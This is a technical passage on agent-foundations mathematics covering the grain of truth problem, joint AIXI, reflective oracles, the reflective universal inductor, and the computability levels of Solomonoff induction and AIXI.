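Making the hypotheses more powerful doesn't solve the problem. If the predictors have a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program ever stops, the diagonal argument still works for programs with the same oracle. Sterkenburg notes that it works again at every higher level of computability. Avoiding the argument requires a different kind of device, such as a reflective oracle, which answers some questions at random.

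### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same problem in repeated games, where each player tries to learn how the others play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players can learn this if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to what the others actually do. But the others are learning and optimising too, so the grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's policy comes from that class.

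Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a formal version. Let 𝒫 be a class of policies and 𝒢 a class of games. Player i faces an environment σᵢ, which combines a game σ with the policies of the other players, and has beliefs in the form of a mixture ξᵢ. The classes contain a grain of truth if, for every player, every game in 𝒢 and every choice of the others' policies from 𝒫,

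$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^{*}_{\xi_i}\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The symbol ≪ means that any event with positive probability in the true environment also has positive probability under the player's beliefs. On the right, π* is a Bayes-optimal policy for those beliefs. It must belong to 𝒫 so that the other players consider it possible.

In a stronger version, the true environment itself has a positive prior weight w, which can be small. Sterkenburg proves that, in sequence prediction, a mixture's total penalty never exceeds that of the true hypothesis by more than log₂(1/w) bits. A weight of 1/1,024 therefore adds at most 10 bits to the total penalty over an infinite game.

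Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let gₜ be the policy that cooperates until t rounds have passed or either player has defected, then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, along with g∞, which never defects first. For illustration, suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A player reaches round 5 without any defections and believes that the other is following g₅ with probability q and g∞ otherwise.

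If the player defects at once, its total discounted payoff from then on is 14. If it cooperates until the other defects, it expects 30 − 18.9q. Defecting in round 6 is never the best choice. The player should therefore keep cooperating if q is below about 0.85, as g∞ does. Otherwise it should defect one round before it expects the other to, as g₄ does.

The best response to any other prior over the class is also in the class. Once someone has defected, the player expects permanent defection and can do no better than defect too. Until then, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and the class contains a policy for each choice.

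This class is small, and adding to it can destroy the property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.5, a player who faces tit-for-tat gets a total of 6 from either always cooperating or always defecting, but 6.67 from alternating, starting with defection. So if we add tit-for-tat to the class, a player who is nearly certain of facing it will want a policy that is neither tit-for-tat nor any gₜ. We could add the alternating policy too, but then we would have to check the best responses to it.

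The extreme cases are of little use. If the class contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others', the property holds but the players have nothing to learn. A class of every possible policy is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to each policy. Wyeth and colleagues recount that several impossibility theorems followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and that researchers found a rich class with the property only once they had reflective oracles.

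### An agent that predicts its own actions

An obvious way to put AIXI into its own hypotheses is to let it predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable universes. Let M be their universal mixture. After a history h, joint AIXI expects action a to produce percept e with probability

$$\frac{M(h\,a\,e)}{M(h\,a)},$$

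and it plans with these probabilities in the same way as AIXI.

Joint AIXI's own actions are evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes, and the agent presses left with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. When it presses left, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9 before any percept arrives, whereas AIXI would change its weights only after the percept.

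Although every hypothesis now contains an agent, joint AIXI itself may not be in its hypothesis class. It chooses actions by maximising expected reward, and Meulemans and colleagues think the resulting policy is probably not lower semicomputable. So the true universe may not be among the hypotheses, even if the environment is computable. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assume an adversary chooses them and study the worst case.

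They use a very simple environment, in which pressing 1 gives a reward of 1 and pressing 0 gives a reward of 0. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already studied sequences in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They found that for some choices of the odd bits, the universal prior's probability for the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, this is the copying environment.

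So there is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI never fully learns that its reward equals its action. The probability it assigns to the correct reward falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often, and the product of these probabilities tends to zero. For AIXI's mixture, the same product never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment, whatever the actions. Treating actions as part of the prediction problem therefore gives a weaker guarantee in this environment than AIXI already had.

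A small change, Solomonoff normalisation, fixes much of this problem. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the total for all of them, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, the normalised probability of the correct reward is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. So on the bad action sequences, the unnormalised agent errs by expecting the history to stop, not by expecting the wrong reward.

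Their proof relies on every deterministic environment in the class being computable, which holds for the same reason that a lower semicomputable deterministic policy is computable. They doubt that the result extends to stochastic environments, but leave the question open. Normalisation also works against self-inclusion. Leike and Hutter report that the normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable, so it falls outside the class it averages over.

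How much the negative result counts against joint AIXI depends on whether joint AIXI would ever choose the bad actions. Those actions must form an incomputable sequence, because if they were computable, the whole history of actions and copied rewards would be computable too, and joint AIXI would learn it. For example, a joint AIXI that settled on pressing 1 forever would soon predict its rewards correctly. On a bad sequence, it would have to press 0 infinitely often, even though pressing 0 never earns a reward. Nobody has shown that it does this, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

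The evidence against AIXI itself is also weaker than many people assume. When Wyeth and Hutter began studying the question, Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. An agent outside its own hypothesis class loses a guarantee of learning, but showing that it will behave badly requires a further argument.

### Four checks on a hypothesis class

Meulemans and colleagues wrote their conditions for embedded universal intelligence with the shortcomings of AIXI and joint AIXI in mind. The full version covers worlds with any number of agents. It requires countable classes of policies, environments and universes, since a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. In brief, a proposal has to pass four checks:

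1. Each class includes everything computable of its kind, and the prior gives every universe in the class some weight.
2. Any policy and any single-agent environment from the classes produce a universe in the class.
3. A policy that optimises on the basis of the mixture over universes is itself one of the policies.
4. If we take an environment for several agents and fix the policies of some of them, the remaining agents face an environment that is also in the class.

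The fourth check allows for copies of the agent. If we fix the second player's policy in the prisoner's dilemma to any π in the class, the game becomes an environment for the first player. If the first player also follows π, the result is a universe in which a player faces a copy of itself. A prior can put nearly all its weight on such universes, and it then describes a player who is almost certain of facing a copy.

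A proposal has to pass all four checks with the same three classes, and the earlier candidates do not. Kalai and Lehrer's class contains its own best responses, but it leaves out most computable policies and all games but one. If we admit everything computable and nothing else, the diagonal argument shows that the mixture over universes is not computable, so we have no reason to expect a policy that plans with it to be computable. If we use joint AIXI's hypotheses, excluding joint AIXI from the policies fails the third check, and including it probably fails the second, because joint AIXI's interaction with a computable environment may not be lower semicomputable.

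Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out changes to an agent's policy. The omission affects the second check, which builds a universe by multiplying, at every step, the policy's probability for the action by the environment's probability for the percept. This assumes that one policy produces all the actions. If radiation rewrites the cleaning robot's program, the robot's later actions come from a different policy, so a theory could pass all four checks and still not identify which rooms the robot should avoid.

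## Build an agent that can predict itself

A reflective oracle escapes the diagonal argument by answering at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015.

### A program that contradicts its oracle

A query consists of a program T, a history x for T to read, and a threshold p. It asks whether T outputs 1 after x with probability above p. T may toss coins, so this probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. T may also run forever without output, so its probabilities of outputting 1 and 0, written λ_T(1|x) and λ_T(0|x), can add up to less than 1. An oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a cutoff q with

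$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)\ \le\ q\ \le\ 1-\lambda_T(0\mid x),$$

such that the oracle always answers yes if p is below q and always answers no if p is above q. If p equals q, it can answer yes with any probability.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The cutoff can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5, so the oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. If T always outputs something, the cutoff equals the probability that it outputs 1.

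*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that queries an oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. The program can make this query because there is a standard way for a program to obtain its own code. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

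1. If 1 − r is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then r is 1, so 1 − r is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − r is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then r is 0, so 1 − r is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r must be exactly 1/2. The threshold then equals the cutoff, the oracle is free to randomise, and r = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to this query with probability 0.5. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

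Random answers prevent a program from establishing that a cutoff is exactly 1/2, although it can locate the cutoff as precisely as it likes by asking about a series of thresholds. When the cutoff is exactly 1/2, the program has no reliable way to do the opposite of what was predicted.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rule for answers has to hold for all programs at once, and it is not obvious that any oracle can satisfy it. The program above shows how the existence proof works. It outputs 1 with probability u = 1 − r. The rule requires r to be 1 when u is above 1/2 and 0 when u is below 1/2, and allows any r when u is exactly 1/2. On a graph, the rule is a step with a vertical riser, and the line u = 1 − r crosses the riser halfway up, at u = r = 1/2. If the oracle could only give fixed answers, there would be a gap in place of the riser and the line would pass through it, so no value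 of r would satisfy the rule.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the original proof to programs with any finite number of possible outputs. For two outputs, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Make two infinite tables. The first gives the probability of a yes for every query. The second gives, for every program at every point in its run, the probability that it will go on to output 1.
2. Define how to update the tables. Each entry in the first becomes 1 if the query's threshold is below the program's probability in the second table, 0 if it is above, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Each entry in the second becomes the probability for the program's next state. If the program tosses a coin or queries the oracle at that point, the entry becomes the weighted average for the states that may follow.
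3. Look for a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted updates. The first table of such a pair is a reflective oracle.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a pair exists.

The theorem applies only if the average of any two permitted updates is also permitted. Random answers make this true, since the average of a definite yes and a definite no is a coin toss. The proof also shows why the oracle can give any answer about programs that never halt. An endless loop keeps returning to the same state, so the second step only requires its probability to equal itself, which is true of any value.

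The proof doesn't construct an oracle. Leike and colleagues later constructed one that is limit-computable.

### From the oracle to a Bayes-optimal policy

Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used reflective oracles in 2015 to define new versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. Their construction has three stages, each of which removes an obstacle for AIXI.

The first stage turns every program into a proper policy. An agent can find a program's cutoff by repeatedly halving an interval. If the cutoff is 0.3, the oracle answers no at 1/2, yes at 1/4, no at 3/8 and no at 5/16, so the cutoff is between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth. The agent never has to run the program, so it doesn't matter whether the program halts. If we take the cutoff as the probability of the first of two actions, the two probabilities always add up to 1.

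With the oracle, a list of all programs is therefore a list of policies that always produce an action. A program that already produced an action every time keeps the same action probabilities, so the list includes every computable policy.

The second stage is a mixture over this list. To predict, an agent has to divide one probability by another, and with the oracle it can approximate the denominator from both sides instead of only from below. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that queries the oracle about its own probabilities for the history so far and uses the result as the denominator. It asks about itself but never runs itself, so there is no infinite regress. The resulting mixture ζ is one of the policies on the list, and for every policy π on the list with prior weight w(π),

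$$\zeta(h)\ \ge\ w(\pi)\,\pi(h),$$

where ζ(h) and π(h) are the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions in h, given its percepts. An agent that predicts others with ζ will therefore learn any policy on the list.

The last stage is to choose an action. The agent can estimate the value of each action from above and below, because distant rewards count for little. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.001. But if two actions have exactly equal values, no finite amount of estimation will reveal the tie, and an agent that waits for a winner will wait forever. Leike and colleagues solve this with a program T that outputs 1 with probability

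$$\lambda_T(1\mid h)=\tfrac12\,\big[V(h,\text{left})-V(h,\text{right})+1\big].$$

The agent asks the oracle whether the probability that T outputs 1 is above 1/2, and goes left if the answer is yes. If left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the agent goes left. If they tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal.

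So a Bayes-optimal policy for these beliefs is itself a program with access to the oracle. It therefore belongs to the class that the beliefs cover, which means the class has a grain of truth. If we build the environments in the same way, we get a reflective version of AIXI, which gives positive weight to worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly, and they supply the missing proof. They also apply the method to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behavior, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will later act as it predicts. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it uses for these predictions,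 but they did not give a class for which this is true. The policies on the list above form such a class.

### What the players learn

In a round of matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The matcher asks the oracle about the other player's program and shows heads if that player is more likely to show heads. The other player, who wants the coins to differ, shows heads if the matcher is more likely to show tails. Together they are in the same position as the program that contradicts its oracle. If the second player showed heads with probability above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, and the second player would then always show tails. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way. Both players must therefore show heads with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

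Here each player knows the other's program. Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who have to learn how the others play. They assume that the game repeats forever and that every player knows its own payoffs, sees all the moves, predicts the others with ζ, and plays a best response. Then, for any ε above zero, with probability one the players will from some point on behave almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing policy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

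This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has some single action that is at least as good as any mixture, and so never needs to randomise. The players randomise only because they let the oracle break exact ties.

The theorem also rules out endless collisions between the two agents in the corridor if they use ζ instead of their counting rule. Each agent earns 0 in a collision but could earn 1 by taking the other side, so endless collisions are far from any equilibrium.

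Knowing the game is essential. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails because it is convinced that any departure from this sequence will probably reduce its reward to 0 for good. The second always plays heads because it believes the same about playing tails. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins a third, which is enough to keep both from taking the risk, although either could win every round by changing its play. Both have a grain of truth, but they never learn that deviating is safe. Agents that explore more, for example by Thompson sampling, avoid this outcome.

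Leike and colleagues add that the theorem for known games requires every player to know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues say this knowledge is unnecessary. ζ covers every policy on the list, so a player doesn't need to assume that its opponents are rational.

### The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young

Before reflective oracles, several theorems suggested that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a range of repeated games that includes matching pennies, no class of policies can satisfy four conditions at once. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, these are:

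1. Every player learns to predict the others.
2. The class still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
3. For some fixed ε above zero, every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the random policy gives a probability above ε.
4. Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

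Here is roughly why these conflict in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher's nearly best response has a deterministic counterpart in the class. Swapping heads and tails in that counterpart gives an opponent that beats it in every round. A matcher that had learned to predict this opponent would know that the counterpart always loses, so the counterpart could not be a good response.

The reflective-oracle class violates the third condition, called purity in Nachbar's theorem. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and define a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle on whether program t is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. Any deterministic program differs from this policy at the step matching its number, so no deterministic program can take only actions that the policy might take.

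Giving up purity seems reasonable for an ideal agent. The class still contains every computable policy, deterministic or not, and the best response in the class is as good as any outside it. But agents lose control over how they break ties. An agent that always went left when two actions tied would expect to earn just as much, but as Leike and colleagues note, deterministic optimal policies typically fall outside the class. The other players would then have no guarantee of learning to predict it.

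Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a theorem in 2001 that is harder to dismiss. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the players' payoffs. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 for winning with heads and 1 for winning with tails. It is indifferent between them only if it expects the other player to show heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 0.495. The chance that it expects exactly this probability is zero, so it will not randomise, and neither will its opponent. Each player then either fails to predict a deterministic opponent or predicts it and fails to exploit the prediction.

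Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, their theorem assumes computable payoffs, so it doesn't cover payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many programs, so such a payoff is almost certain to be a number that no program in their class can produce. Second, when payoffs are computable, the oracle can produce exact ties. Suppose programs that never halt carry 2% of the weight in the matcher's beliefs, and the rest contribute 0.49 to heads and 0.49 to tails. The oracle divides the remaining 0.02 between heads and tails, so the probability of heads can be anything from 0.49 to 0.51, including the exact value that makes the matcher indifferent.

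This answer is consistent, but it requires a stronger assumption than giving up purity does. The players' randomness now depends on a tie that is exact to infinitely many decimal places, and nothing the players observe could produce such a tie without the oracle. The assumption can't be defended by saying that real payoffs are never arbitrary real numbers, because real agents don't compute values to infinitely many places either. Agents that could treat nearly equal actions as equal would not need exact ties, and the agents in the second construction can do this.

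### An oracle for the mixture itself

Reflective oracles answer questions about individual programs, and the mixture comes later. Meulemans and colleagues instead start with an oracle for the mixture. Their hypotheses are universes, in the form of programs that write out a whole history of actions and percepts bit by bit. Each program M has a prior weight w(M) and can query the oracle. The mixture is

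$$\rho(h)=\sum_{M} w(M)\,\lambda_M(h),$$

where λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output begins with h. A query names a bit b, a threshold p and a history h, and asks whether ρ gives b a probability above p as the next bit after h. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If they are equal, it may answer at random. The mixture ρ is called a reflective universal inductor, because it averages over programs that can query the oracle about ρ.

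Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every lower semicomputable universal prior, some oracle satisfies this definition, though there may be more than one. They also prove that in any universe in the class, ρ's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

Putnam's diagonal argument is a good test. Let D be a program among ρ's hypotheses that queries the oracle on whether ρ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes the opposite bit. Whenever ρ's probability for a 1 differs from 1/2, D writes the bit that ρ gave a probability below 1/2, and ρ incurs a penalty of more than one bit. But if D has a prior weight of 1/1,024, ρ's expected total penalty can exceed D's by at most 10 bits, so this happens fewer than 10 times on average. After that, ρ gives a 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, the oracle answers at random, and D's output approaches a series of fair coin tosses.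 ρ has then learned to predict D as well as any predictor could.

The construction limits how many times a program can query the oracle. Before it writes each bit, the program must calculate a number N without using the oracle, and it can then make at most N queries. N can be arbitrarily large, but the proof that the oracle exists requires this cap.

This limits how an agent can plan. It can work out in advance how many queries it needs to estimate any of ρ's probabilities to a given precision, but an exact value may take infinitely many. With two actions and four possible percepts, each step can go eight ways, which gives 512 possible futures over three steps and about a billion over ten. The agent can evaluate all of these approximately under the cap, but it can't evaluate an infinite plan.

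Meulemans and colleagues therefore define agents that look k steps ahead and choose an action whose estimated value is within ε of the best. If k and ε follow a computable schedule, a program that stays within the cap can carry out the agent's policy. Putting one or more such agents into an environment that also stays within the cap produces a universe in the class. This construction and a version of reflective oracles for universes both pass the four checks on a hypothesis class, and Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting agents embedded AIXI.

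As k grows without bound and ε shrinks to zero, groups of these agents approach a state in which each agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs, and its experience gives it no reason to change them. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can still be wrong about actions it never tries.

### Three differences between the constructions

Reflective oracles allow agents to plan over an infinite horizon, while an agent with a reflective universal inductor can only extend its horizon over time. Suppose a bounded agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its prediction of itself for the rest. Meulemans and colleagues show that it must keep increasing the depth of its planning if it is to approach the ideal in every case. For any fixed number of steps, they construct a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best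 response to its own beliefs. The result holds with either oracle or with none. It disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that a condition under which one-step planning is enough holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Under that condition, once the agent has learned that it makes good one-step plans, its self-prediction takes them into account, so planning one more step amounts to a two-step plan, and repeating this extends the horizon indefinitely.

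The second difference is that a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors, because each agent builds its own mixture from the oracle's answers about individual programs. A reflective universal inductor has one built-in prior, which every agent using it shares. This is a serious limitation for a theory of how separate agents reason about one another. Two agents can give the same universe weights of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰ without either being mistaken, but one inductor cannot represent both.

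Programs that never halt are a problem for reflective oracles. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses left, one with weight 0.8 that outputs a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, and one with weight 0.2 that is stuck in a loop. A reflective universal inductor gives 0.4 to each bit and 0.2 to the possibility that the universe stops. If another bit arrives, the stuck program's weight drops to zero. A reflective oracle instead divides the stuck program's 0.2 between the two bits arbitrarily. If it assigns all 0.2 to a 1 and a 1 arrives, the stuck program's weight rises from 0.2 to 1/3, even though that program predicted nothing.

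Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a conceptual drawback, since the arbitrary part of the mixture has nothing to do with simplicity. They point out that it does little harm to prediction, because the agent still converges to the right probabilities in computable environments and the usual bound on its total penalty still holds. Wyeth and colleagues use the same freedom to create exact ties in their reply to Foster and Young. The reflective universal inductor can't use non-halting programs in this way. But its agents depend less on exact ties, because an agent with an error allowance of ε can randomise between actions whose values differ by less than ε.

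### Must all agents share one oracle?

The convergence theorem for known games assumes that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. For example, two drivers approach each other on a road with no rules. Each keeps left if the other is more likely than not to keep left, and otherwise keeps right. An oracle that predicts both will keep left is consistent, and so is one that predicts both will keep right. The drivers pass safely if they share either oracle, but if they use different ones, they crash even though each makes the best choice given its oracle's predictions.

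If the drivers met repeatedly, they might learn from their crashes, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable. A player with a different oracle could therefore behave in a way that its opponent's prior excludes, so that prior would no longer contain a grain of truth. The players also can't simply have private oracles, because each oracle would have to answer questions about programs that use the others.

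The assumption of a common oracle matters only when an agent predicts other agents of its own kind. The hypothesis class includes all computable behaviour, so an agent with a private oracle can still learn to predict any number of computable opponents. An agent that predicts itself uses only one oracle, so it doesn't need the assumption either. Wyeth and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share something like a reflective oracle.

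The reflective universal inductor requires agents to share even more, a prior as well as an oracle. But it also makes clearer what sharing an oracle would involve, because the oracle is just access to a predictive model. Copies of one AI system could plausibly share such a model, but there would be no reason for systems designed separately by different people to share one.

The objection therefore doesn't refute the central result that an agent can consistently believe in a world containing itself and others as capable as it is. But it does narrow the kind of agent for which the constructions are an ideal. More computing power might bring an agent closer to an ideal reasoner with a particular oracle, but it would not by itself lead two strangers to the same oracle. They would need a common origin or some other way to coordinate, and neither construction shows how they would get one.

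## Find out whether the limit can be computed or approximated

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to build one, and AIXI's formula sums over infinitely many programs. Agents with finite computers can approach such an ideal only if some program's answers converge to it as the program runs. Leike and Hutter require this of any model of a perfect agent, because a model that fails it would be "useless to guide practical research".

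### Four levels of computability

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels for a function f, such as the probability that an ideal agent takes a given action after a given history:

1. f is computable if a program prints its exact value and stops.
2. f is estimable if a program accepts any error allowance above zero and stops with an answer within it. The square root of 2 is estimable. For an allowance of 0.001, the program can answer 1.414.
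3. f is lower semicomputable if a program produces an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that converge to f.
4. f is limit-computable if a program's estimates converge to f, whether they rise or fall along the way.

Each level includes the ones before it. Many authors also call estimable functions computable, so "computable environments" usually covers the first two levels.

Suppose we want to know whether a certain program ever stops. A guesser can run the program, answer "no" for as long as it keeps running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guesser changes its answer at most once and always ends up right, so the answer is limit-computable. But while the program is still running, the guesser can't tell whether it will stop later. No computable rule gives, for every program, how long to wait before trusting a "no". Otherwise we could solve the halting problem by running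 each program for that long, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

The necessary wait grows extremely fast with the size of the program. Among Turing machines with two symbols and four internal states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 107 steps. With five states, the slowest takes 47,176,870.

Some questions don't even have a guesser of this kind, such as whether a program stops on every possible input. A guesser can test more and more inputs, but no guesser settles on the right answer for every program.

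### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

The main candidates stand at different levels:

| Candidate | Level |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal planning in a known computable environment | computable |
| AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length | computable |
| Solomonoff's prior probability of a string | lower semicomputable |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next bit | limit-computable |
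| AIXI up to a small error, if all rewards count | limit-computable |
| AIXI up to a small error, in its original infinite-horizon definition | not limit-computable for some reference machines |
| Exact AIXI | not computable for any reference machine |
| Reflective AIXI | limit-computable with a suitable oracle |

Solomonoff's predictions are ratios of two rising estimates, so they can move up and down before they settle. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that normalising the prior keeps it limit-computable. For at least some reference machines, the prior stops being limit-computable if we remove the weight of every program that eventually stops producing output, because this requires knowing which programs produce output forever.

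Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every reference machine by constructing an environment that punishes obedience:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. An environment can then run that program, give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program prescribes, and give 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it.
2. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it a positive prior weight, say 1/1,024.
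3. AIXI follows its policy and receives nothing but zeros. It learns to predict them, so the value it expects from its policy eventually falls below 1/1,024.
4. The environment has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight is still at least 1/1,024. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at least 1/1,024.
5. AIXI's policy is then not the best one by its own beliefs, which contradicts its definition.

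Approximating AIXI runs into two further obstacles, the first of which is ties between actions. Reflective agents let their oracle break these ties. AIXI has no oracle, but allowing a small error also removes this obstacle. The agent can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by some small margin. Because the estimates converge, the agent must eventually stop switching. The allowed error can shrink over the agent's life at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter do not consider it very restrictive.

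The second obstacle is that AIXI's original infinite-horizon definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the world continues without rewards. An agent that knows this and uses the original definition presses the second button. Checking whether a world goes on forever is like checking whether a program stops on every input, so allowing some error doesn't help. Leike and Hutter therefore redefine value to count every reward the agent receives. With this change, for every reference machine and any chosen error, there is a limit-computable policy within that error of AIXI.

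The limit may still not be computable. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment in which the agent sees a number n and has two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The risky button gives a reward of 1 forever if program number n halts, and otherwise the world ends. The values of the two buttons differ by at least 1/8, so an agent with an error below 1/9 has to press the right one, which solves the halting problem. An approximation that runs the program for a limited time has to press the safe button unless it has seen the program halt.

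AIXI is incomputable because it has to learn by weighing every program, including those that may stop responding, and not because it has to plan ahead. If an agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and certain to continue, a program can find a policy as close to optimal as required. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes this kind of planning, where the optimal policy is mathematically clear and only the computation is hard, from learning in an unknown environment.

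### A program that converges to a reflective oracle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a program whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to programs with any finite number of outputs. It puts all possible queries in a numbered list and then searches through tables of answers:

1. A table at level k gives the probability of a yes for each of the first k queries, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
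2. To check a table, the search runs the programs in those queries for k steps. It rejects the table if any answer already conflicts with what they have output.
3. From a table that passes, the search moves to a table at level k + 1 that also passes and that changes no earlier answer by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.
4. If no such table exists, the search goes back and tries another.

Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every level, so the search always has a table left to try. Each level has finitely many tables, so the search eventually stops changing its table at that level. In the simplest version, with two outputs, level 10 has ten queries with 1,025 possible answers each, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tables. Once the search has settled on the right one, later changes to any of its answers add up to less than 1/1,024. But the search may reach level 1,000 or level 1,000,000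 before it finds that its table at level 10 can't be extended any further. Like the halting guesser, it changes its answer at each level only finitely often, but no computable rule can determine when it has made the last change.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. If a program reads a number and then loops forever, the definition allows any answer to a query about its output. An oracle's answers for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on can therefore form any infinite sequence of bits. There are uncountably many such sequences but only countably many programs, so some of the sequences are not the limit of any program. If the oracle is limit-computable, the reflective class of environments includes every computable environment, and every environment in the class is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any non-estimable distribution is computable with every reflective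 oracle.

Reflective AIXI therefore has what Wyeth and Hutter call a stochastic anytime algorithm. We can stop the search at any time, calculate action probabilities from the current table, and sample an action from them. They point out that no one has shown as good a result for exact AIXI.

The reflective construction also makes hypotheses and predictions computable with the same oracle. Solomonoff's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, but his predictions are in general only limit-computable, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that adding any deterministic oracle reproduces this gap one level higher. Kusum constructs a universal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class, so a program that converges to this predictor gives access to all of them. The reflective predictor learns to copy the preceding bit even when an adversary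 chooses the bits to be copied, which the unnormalised Solomonoff prior can fail to do.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective universal inductor exists, but their proof doesn't show whether any such inductor is limit-computable. The search above doesn't apply directly, because it relies on detecting a wrong answer about an individual program in finite time. The inductor's oracle has to compare the probability of a history plus one more bit with the probability of the history alone. Like Solomonoff's predictions, the ratio of the two can rise or fall as more programs produce output, so a table that seems wrong may turn out to be right, and the search could never safely reject it. A proof of limit-computability would need some other method.

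### AIXItl

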